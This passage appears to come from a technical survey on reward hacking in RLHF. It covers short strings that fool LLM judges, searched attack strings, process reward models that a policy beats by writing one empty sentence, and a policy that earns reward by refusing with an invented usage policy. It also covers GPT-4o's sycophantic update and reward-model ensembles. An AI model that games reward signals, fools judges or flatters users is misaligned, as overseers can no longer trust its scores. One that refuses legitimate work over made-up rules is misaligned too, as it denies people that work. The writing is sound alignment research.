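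In a version of the attack with a different scrambling, responses averaged about 7 points when cut to 1,792 tokens but scored above 30 at the full 2,048. This looks like a length effect in a region that no audit set covers, although the last 256 tokens may also contain something that raises the score for reasons other than length.

An ordinary policy trained with a KL penalty would almost certainly never write this multilingual gibberish. By the $\beta\log(1/p)$ rule from the theory section, with $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 26 points makes up for a starting probability of about $10^{-114}$. A 2,048-token response stays above this limit only if its tokens have a typical probability of 88% or more, and the gibberish is far less predictable than that. Without a KL penalty, the only protection is that the policy must sample such text by chance before it can learn to repeat it.

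### Short strings that fool model judges

Many training runs now use a language model as the judge. In the version researchers have attacked most, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs yes or no. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in this setup by accident when a policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during an ordinary training run. The policy had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking these as correct.

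They then tried ten such strings, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time on average. GPT-4o averaged 15% and Claude 4 averaged 12%, but their rates reached 54% and 58% on the worst combinations of string and question set.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the flaw to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school math fell from 88% to zero. On open-ended questions, which judges often need to see, it fell only from 62% to 50%.

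To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labeled it wrong. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a new judge, Master-RM, on the combined set. The added sentences included none of the ten test strings, yet the 7-billion-parameter version of Master-RM accepted those strings only 0.1% of the time. Its agreement with human graders was as good as GPT-4o's.

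This is close to a trained invariance, since the judge learned to give no credit for an opening phrase, and it generalized to phrases outside its training data. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later tested it with strings found by search. They had a judge's own language model generate likely continuations of one to seven tokens at the place in the prompt where a solution belongs, then kept those that turned a "no" into a "yes". A policy might plausibly write these strings, because they are likely continuations. In 22 of the 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four datasets, at least one string worked on more than 90% of questions.

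Against Master-RM, the new strings worked on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, compared with almost none for the original ten, so the repair mostly held. These figures count a question if any one of the strings works, so they overstate how often a typical string works. They may also understate what a determined attacker could do, because Li and colleagues found the strings by searching against other models, not Master-RM itself. When they appended the strings to a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, Master-RM accepted none of the resulting responses.

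*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such verifiers, treats the 90% figures as an upper bound for the same reason, since realistic appended strings did much worse. It also reports that simple patterns succeed in up to 78% of cases against judges that write out a verdict, but hardly affect verifiers that only output a score. However, Zhang and colleagues' targets also output only a score, and a learned attacker fooled them nearly every time.

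### Systems that beat old attacks and lost to new ones

Defenses for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against attacks designed to break them. An adversarial image contains a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier mislabel it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen published defenses they studied, usually with simpler attacks than the developers had used. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of these defenses, but one common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that training on adversarial images gives lasting protection, but lowers accuracy on normal images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

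Go is a closer parallel because the attacker is also a trained policy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, could lose to an opponent that gets it to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against the improved program, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation on the old trick.

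Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense did only somewhat better. The final program beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, won 81% of games. The new attacker won less often when the program searched more moves ahead, so the defense had made attacks harder without preventing them.

Reward models are in a similar position to KataGo, since a policy in training can test its responses on the current reward model thousands of times. But a successful attack doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary training would find the same weakness. KataGo trained by playing against itself, which is also a search for winning moves, and that search did not teach it to handle the ring.

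### From attack rates to ordinary training

Adv-RM's attacker and an ordinary policy have different objectives. In the example with three responses, an ordinary policy would choose the good answer, which scores 1.5, over the gibberish, which scores 0.5. Adv-RM's threshold is only the average score of ordinary responses, so a successful attack shows that a bad response can score above that average. An optimized policy usually scores well above it already, and will exploit a flaw only if doing so scores higher than the alternatives it can find.

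Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They measured how often their strings fooled several judges, then used those judges in ordinary GRPO training on math problems, mostly with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers, out of 8,000 in the main runs.

| Judge | Questions on which a string fooled it, % | Runs that collapsed |
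|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 99.4 | None |
| General-verifier | 0.0 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on the strings | 0.4 | 0 of 10 |

(The first three percentages are for the MATH dataset, and the last is an average over four datasets, using strings held out of training.)

Across different judges, the attack rate had almost no predictive value. Omni-Judge was mainly vulnerable to formatting markers that separate the turns of a chat, which the small policy never found. General-verifier resisted the strings, but when a solution broke off early, it made up an answer and then approved it. Its score of zero also depends on the test, since Zhao and colleagues had fooled what appears to be the same verifier on 67% of MATH questions with a single blank space.

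The attack rate was much more informative when comparing a single judge before and after hardening. Training Qwen3-30B on the strings cut the average number of wrong answers it accepted from 655 to 42 per run. Most of the wrong answers the original judge accepted were empty responses, which the policy had discovered by itself. The hardened judge rejected nearly all of these too, so the protection extended beyond the strings used in training, at least against a very small policy.

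Ordinary training can also find flaws that a disagreement-based attack would miss. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies against the small judges using GRPO, with no reward for disagreement and no KL penalty. On a fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge still ended with high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold judge, the usual pattern of overoptimization.

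With the reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy earned high scores from both that judge and the gold judge by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that the refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses and found this strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but this didn't work. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which rated the policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark. If Adv-RM had used either of these judges as its second model, its attacker would have lost reward for finding this strategy.

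## Policies trained against reward models that passed invariance tests

The most direct test of a trained invariance is to confirm on a fixed test set that a reward model ignores a feature, optimize a policy against that reward model, and then examine what the policy writes. Few published experiments do all three steps. But many papers that introduce a correction also train a policy with it, and most of those report that the policy improved.

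### Results from the papers that introduced the methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and recorded what each reported about the resulting policies. Their survey covers RRM, which moves responses between prompts; ODIN, which gives length its own output; and Crome, which Srivastava and colleagues train on rewritten answers. The table below also includes Yang and colleagues' factored representation.

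| Method | Optimization | Standard reward model → with the method | Other measurements on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | DPO, Gemma-2-9b-it | 33.5% → 52.5% length-controlled wins on AlpacaEval 2 | Length |
| Crome | Three rounds of DPO, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 52.4% → 59.9% length-controlled wins on AlpacaEval 2 | Length |
| Crome | Best-of-32, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 44.8% wins and 21.9% losses against the standard model's choice, GPT-4 as judge | Refusals |
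| *ODIN* | PPO and ReMax, Vicuna-7B | Higher scores at the same response length | Length |
| Factored representation | PPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.1% → 89.6% correct on unfamiliar math sets | None |

(ReMax is another reinforcement learning algorithm. On AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the length-controlled figure estimates how often the response would win if both were equally long.)

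RRM's gain of 19 points is large, and its policy also wrote shorter responses than the standard one. Crome's DPO policy wrote responses about 4% shorter. On these measures, the invariance seems to hold and quality seems to rise in both cases. But each result comes from a single starting policy and has no estimate of uncertainty. Standard DPO is also a mild test, because the reward model never scores anything the trained policy writes. Crome's three rounds are a stronger test, because each round used new responses from the current policy.

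For the best-of-n comparison, Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4 compare Crome's choice with the standard reward model's on the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench. Crome won 28.1% and lost 13.9% at $n=4$, and won 44.8% and lost 21.9% at $n=32$. They interpret the consistent gains as $n$ grows as evidence of robustness to rare spurious features, but Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons at both settings. The share of ties fell from 58% to 33%, presumably because two reward models are less likely to pick the same response from a larger set. 32 samples per prompt are also too few to test robustness to rare features well. If one response in 10,000 had some undeserved bonus, only about ten of the 2,985 prompts would have such a response among their samples.

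Crome also did well on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The responses it selected complied with fewer harmful requests than those the standard model selected, and here the advantage did grow with $n$. Refusals of harmless prompts were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common, a very small drift in another feature.

*ODIN*'s results have held up less well. Lamparth and colleagues summarize two replications by other groups. In one, the *ODIN* policy won 28% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 31%, although the policies were matched by training step, not by response length. In the other, its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, against 19.0% for the standard policy. That is also below the starting model's 17.0%, so the run may have gone wrong.

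PRISM penalizes several measured features at once, and Ye and colleagues report that downstream policies depended less on shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues leave PRISM's outcome undetermined because the evidence doesn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's responses.

An older, simpler experiment by Singhal and colleagues is more informative than most of these because it includes failures. They balanced their preference data by length, retrained their reward models and ran PPO again. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the new policy beat the standard one in 57% of simulated comparisons. On synthetic dialogues, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won 44% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also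 fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and the PPO run apparently failed. The policy improved only where balancing removed the correlation and left a usable reward.

Most of these comparisons use language models as judges, but human raters evaluated one method that trains a small extra model to absorb length bias and discards that model before PPO. They preferred the method's policy to the standard one in 57% of comparisons, with ties counted as half, and its responses were shorter in all six configurations.

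### Training with an answer key

Yang and colleagues' math experiments measure true reward better, by checking whether the final answer is correct. The team ran PPO for one pass through the training prompts and tracked the learned reward and the policy's accuracy during training. Their baselines included GoalRM, which uses a contrastive loss to separate preferred from rejected responses, and InfoRM, which limits how much information reaches the reward head but has no separate "non-causal" vector.

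| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, % | Policy's accuracy on familiar sets, % | Policy's accuracy on unfamiliar sets, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Standard | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| Factored representation | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

Learned reward and true accuracy followed the same trend throughout training with the factored reward model. With each of the other reward models, accuracy declined at some point while the learned reward did not. This is the strongest favorable result for any of the invariance methods because a judge's preferences cannot explain it.

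It's less clear that invariance to length produced the gain. GoalRM achieved roughly 80% of that gain over the standard reward model, although its scores varied much more with length. Yang and colleagues measured length sensitivity on the preferred responses in a fixed test set, not on what the policies wrote after PPO. The result fits the good case, but the claim that the invariance still held at the end of training is an inference from the rising accuracy.

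The InfoRM row shows that the fixed test was a poor guide to how the policy would perform. InfoRM's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was within half a point of the standard model's, but the policy trained against it lost 30 points of accuracy during training. The policy had begun to write truncated solutions that left out the required box around the final answer, so part of the loss reflects formatting rather than mathematical ability. The baseline reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, which may have encouraged the truncation.

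Fixed tests can also miss improvements. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its preference accuracy by at most one point, but human raters found the resulting PPO policy clearly more useful.

On open-ended dialogue, Qwen3-Max judged the factored model's policy better in 55% of comparisons, the standard model's policy better in 12%, and the rest ties. The judge's instructions don't mention length, so they wouldn't have corrected any bias toward longer answers.

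### Process reward models that ignored rewording

A closer test of invariance is to edit the trained policy's own responses and score them again. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) did this with two kinds of process reward models, which score each step of a solution and not just the whole. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, and a solution gets the score of its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, and a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. All scores lie between 0 and 1.

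The study has three tiers, each with more optimization pressure than the one before: fixed edits, a gradient-based attack, and ordinary reinforcement learning. For the edits, GPT-4o rewrote thousands of solutions, checked that each rewrite had changed only what it was supposed to, and left the cases with the largest score changes for people to inspect. The average changes in score were as follows:

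| Edit | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Solution placed under an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models nearly ignored the four edits that preserve meaning, and the change was below 0.1 for the vast majority of individual solutions. Nobody had trained either model specifically for this. Their reactions to real errors were uneven. (The averages for unrelated questions conflict with the paper's plots, in which Skywork's score typically falls by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changes.)

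In the next tier, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then tried the strings on eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025. Adding 100 tokens raised the new solutions' average score from 0.31 to 0.92 under the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. Under the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the best result was a rise from 0.32 to 0.39. The attack failed against Qwen, where the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.44 even on the solutions used for the search. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's use of the lowest step score, but the search itself may also have been poor, since it ended below its starting point.

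The next experiment used ordinary training. GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. Under the small Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. The rising reward for wrong answers shows that the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. The flat accuracy doesn't show that training harmed the policy, because a model this small can rarely solve such problems.

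To find out which errors, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics. The starting policy's solutions had averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's averaged 0.641. After rewording, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.472. Rewording therefore removed

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

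of the gain.

Rewording changed Skywork's score by an average of 0.02 on the fixed set and by 0.169 on the optimized policy's solutions. The larger change may not mean that optimization broke an invariance, because the first number comes from the 7-billion-parameter model and the second from the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which was also far easier to attack. The small model may have been sensitive to wording all along. Scoring reworded solutions from the starting policy with the small model would show whether it was.

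Rewording heavily optimized text should also lower its reward somewhat. Training favors whichever wordings happen to score well, and a rewrite replaces them with ordinary ones, so the score falls even if the reward model has no general preference for any style. In this case the policy still exploits wording, but through many small errors rather than one large bias that an invariance method could target.

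The other 57% of the gain survived rewording, although nearly all the answers remained wrong. So the small Skywork model is probably sensitive to wording on the policy's own responses and also makes some separate error in judging the mathematics.

The Qwen model gives cleaner evidence because it is the only one that went through all three tiers. Its scores were robust to rewording and to the attack. But when a policy was trained against it with GRPO, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and the policy's accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

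This works because Qwen scores each step using only the question and the steps so far, and the solution gets the lowest of these scores. Adding a step can therefore lower a solution's score but never raise it. If three sound steps score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the full solution gets 0.90, while a policy that stops after the first step gets 0.99. An opening sentence that makes no mathematical statement contains no error to find. The edits in the first tier couldn't reveal this because they made steps wordier or terser but never removed most of the solution.

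Rewording the empty sentence would presumably not change its score, so the invariance probably held here. The policy exploited a different error that was much larger than any preference for style.

### A length penalty added from outside

The same pattern may explain the GRPO experiment of Lamparth and colleagues described near the beginning, though the evidence is less clear. The reward came from a Skywork model, and the full results cover penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting:

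| Measurement | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty is a useful test of what a policy does when the reward for one feature is removed. It does not test a trained invariance, because the penalty changes the reward from outside the reward model, which keeps whatever preference for length it had.

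These figures add to the earlier doubt about whether optimization moved from length to confidence or the penalty overcorrected. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct, though a cap of 256 tokens per response may have limited the increase. The larger penalty reduced the average length to 22 tokens below the policy's starting average.

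The accuracy figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at the larger penalty. Lamparth and colleagues suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident responses when the prompt and length are the same, but they didn't run this check. Without that check, overcorrection and a switch to another error explain the lost accuracy about equally well.

The reward model certainly had other errors that a policy could exploit. In a separate audit of the same model, researchers tested 17 features using rewrites that kept length constant. For ten of them, the reward model favored the feature while a stronger language model judged it worse. These ten included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details.

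Another group applied the same kind of penalty in PPO with a different reward model and three larger policies. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. A length penalty doesn't target refusals, so this is consistent with the policy moving to a different error. But the group only gave examples of the refusals and did not compare their rate with that of an unpenalized policy.

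### Corrections that work across prompts but not within them

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections: the fitted curve that Huang and colleagues subtract from finished scores, and the activation edit of Fein and colleagues. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest, and repeated the selection with each correction.

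Across all AlpacaEval responses together, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so the next table gives the correlation within prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's choices against the uncorrected model's.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: original | With fitted curve | With activation edit | Wins with fitted curve, % | Wins with activation edit, % |
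|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

With the fitted curve, three of the five reward models became more sensitive to length within prompts. On grade-school math problems, four of the five did, this time favoring longer answers.

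A length correction can remove the overall correlation between length and score but still leave a length bias within every prompt. In a small example, an easy question has answers of 500 and 700 characters, which score 1.0 and 1.1. A hard question has answers of 1,500 and 1,700 characters, which score 3.0 and 3.1. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 1.94 points per 1,000 characters, mostly because the hard question has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting this line brings the overall correlation to zero. But it also takes 0.39 points more from the longer answer to each question than from the shorter one, so the longer answer goes from scoring 0.10 higher to scoring 0.29 lower.

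*ODIN*'s quality score had the same weakness. Lamparth and colleagues say their retest reveals a gap between the data used for measurement and the data that matter for optimization. It does, but the gap was already present in the starting policy's responses, before any selection. The retest shows that developers had driven the wrong statistic to zero, not that a correct invariance broke down under search.

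Quality changed little. With the fitted curve, win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, close enough to even that the judge's treatment of length could matter. In another experiment, changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The clearest loss was on math, where the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Huang and colleagues' own DPO experiments had been much more favorable, raising length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

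The activation edit did better, bringing the within-prompt correlation with length closer to zero for all five reward models and improving the choices of four. On what was measured, those four fit the good case. The exception was the Allen Institute model, whose choices won only 46.2% of the time even though its correlation with length nearly vanished. Either the edit removed some of the reward for substance, or selection began to exploit another error. The experiment tracked no features besides length, so the results don't show which.

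There is little evidence of an invariance failing specifically on a trained policy's responses, and the best of it comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). Lamparth and colleagues cite measurements by Park and colleagues (2024), who added a length penalty to the DPO objective. With ordinary DPO, length correlated weakly with the implicit reward on responses like the training data, but substantially on responses the trained policy wrote. Policies trained with the penalty wrote shorter responses, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on those responses in 11 of 12 settings.

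This pattern is expected when an invariance breaks, but explained variance doesn't show the direction of the effect. The penalized reward may still have favored length, or it may have overcorrected and favored brevity. Quality fell in at least one configuration, with the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts dropping from about 56% to about 45% under weak KL regularization.

### What the 30 papers measured

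Of the 30 works in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, five had a setting in which the true reward fell. For two of these five (the fitted curve and the activation edit), the evidence comes from the retest above. Twelve others reported that policies improved. The remaining thirteen either trained no policy or did not separate the effect of the correction from other changes.

Hardly any of the twelve favorable papers measured a nuisance feature other than length in the policy's responses, and none of the 30 papers measured confidence in them. A policy that became more confident or more flattering could therefore have looked like a success in almost any of the twelve, particularly if the judge and the reward model rewarded the same features.

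None of the 30 therefore meets Lamparth and colleagues' standard for a certified success, but missing measurements are not evidence of failures that went undetected. Twelve papers report better policies, and a few of those used human judges or objective tasks, so these corrections probably often help at the moderate levels of optimization their developers used. The papers provide much less evidence about whether the reward models still ignored the targeted feature at the end of training.

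One method in the survey subtracts a sycophancy score, read from the reward model's activations, from the reward. With one reward model, sycophantic feedback on poems became more common as $n$ in best-of-$n$ selection rose to 32, and the correction reversed this trend. With a second reward model, sycophancy was already falling without the correction. So the correction still worked at $n = 32$, but nobody checked the quality of the feedback.

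### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

The best-known failure of this kind in a deployed product also involved sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

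The episode confirms that a policy can pick up a nuisance feature while the usual tests look good. It shows very little else, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish reward scores for the model's responses before and after training. OpenAI also did not report in its account that any of the reward models had passed a test of invariance to flattery. If the new signal rewarded flattery from the start, optimization had no invariance to break, and the case fits none of the three outcomes.

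## Ensembles of reward models

Two reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds usually give similar scores on a test set, but they may fail on different kinds of unusual text. For example, both might ignore padding in most answers, but one might reward it in answers that end with a numbered list. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, called its members, so that a policy gains less from a flaw in any one of them. An invariance that one member loses on the policy's responses could still hold in the combined score.

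### Ways to combine the scores

With $k$ members and scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the three most common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The penalty here is the variance of the scores, multiplied by a chosen weight $\lambda$. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

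Suppose all five members of an ensemble score a concise answer 1.0. Four also score the padded version 1.0, but the fifth has lost its invariance to padding on this kind of text and scores it 3.0.

| Rule | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.0 | 1.08 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Taking the mean shrinks the undeserved bonus from 2 points to 0.4, which a policy can still exploit. The variance penalty nearly cancels this bonus, but it cancels a smaller share of small ones. With five members and $\lambda = 0.5$, any bonus below 2.5 points from a single member still raises the combined score, though never by more than 0.125 points.

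The minimum removes the bonus entirely, but it protects only against overrating. If the fifth member gave the padded answer −1.0, the minimum would fall by 2 points and the mean by only 0.4, so the minimum would break the invariance by penalizing padding.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change its loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that this can make the minimum and the median meaningless. For example, a member that scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do would set the minimum by itself. To fix this, the paper adds a small loss on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every member's scores toward zero.

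### Ensembles against a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* was the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in RLHF for language models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most ensemble members had 44 million. The researchers trained five members on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

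They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. The ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy labels. When the labels were noisy, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its members reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated the rest with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which made the final policy considerably worse. Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and the benefit persisted when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as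 the policy.

This design favors ensembles because it leaves out one major source of shared error. A bias in human labels would mislead every member, but here, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a bias in the gold model could not count as an error. The flipped labels were random and favored no feature. The members could still share errors from their common pretrained model or from gaps in the data.

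### Different pretraining, different errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors.

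The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but they disagreed more about outputs selected for high reward. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The average gain was 1.96 points under reward models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 1.68 under those with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and comparing only models with the same pretraining would have revealed less than half of that.

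Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five, either from one pretraining run or from five different ones. The clearest results come from reinforcement learning on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. A much larger reward model, trained on the same preferences, scored the resulting policies:

| Reward | KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
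| Mean of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

As the coefficient fell, the ensemble with different pretraining reached a higher peak score and still declined afterwards, though by less. These scores may be too favorable. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on the preference data, detected more reward hacking when it evaluated policies trained on the largest reward models.

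The differences were smaller with 3-billion-parameter members. On Reddit summaries, the best of 64 samples beat the starting policy's output 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90.0% when the members had different pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less than which members were in the ensemble. The mean usually did as well as any other rule, and the minimum reached 88.3% with different pretraining.

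### Averaging weights instead of scores

Five members cost five times as much to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the members' weights into a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the full set of weights of member $i$. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch normally ruins both. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay close enough together that the averaged network is at least as accurate as its members are on average. WARM therefore can't use separately pretrained members, the most useful kind in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Its members differ in data order, learning rate, dropout and, in one variant, the fine-tuning checkpoint from which they start.

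On a summarization task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to a separate preference model. Averaging more reward models improved the policy and delayed the eventual fall in quality, but did not prevent it.

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging keeps the "invariant predictive mechanisms" and discards what each run has memorized in its own way from mislabeled examples. "Invariant" here means the same across training runs. If the labels favor long answers, every run will learn a preference for length, so weight averaging would preserve that bias.

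### Flaws that every member has

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the optimized policies had drifted far from the training data, and found five that their most diverse ensembles did not prevent:

| Task | Change in the policy's responses | Is it a nuisance feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | About 50% of answers contained lists, against 8% in the preference data | Yes, it is formatting |
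| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Yes, where the extra length is padding |
| Reddit summaries | The amount of text copied from the post doubled | Partly, since heavy copying can also make a summary worse |
| News summaries | Summaries became much shorter | Yes, where the content stays the same |
| News summaries | Fewer summaries included numbers | No, this is lost content |

The lists are the most surprising case because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. They therefore don't meet the part of the definition that requires a correlation with the labels, and checking the preference data would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

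The problem with the news summaries is different because their reward measured only whether the article supported the summary. A short, vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so the ensemble members may have scored it correctly. If so, adding more members would not help.

A disagreement penalty does little against such flaws because the members extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose five members add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for every 100 extra tokens. For 1,000 extra tokens, the average bonus is 10 points but the variance is only 0.5, so a penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance subtracts 0.25 points. The penalty grows with the square of the extra length, but it cancels the bonus only at 40,000 extra tokens.

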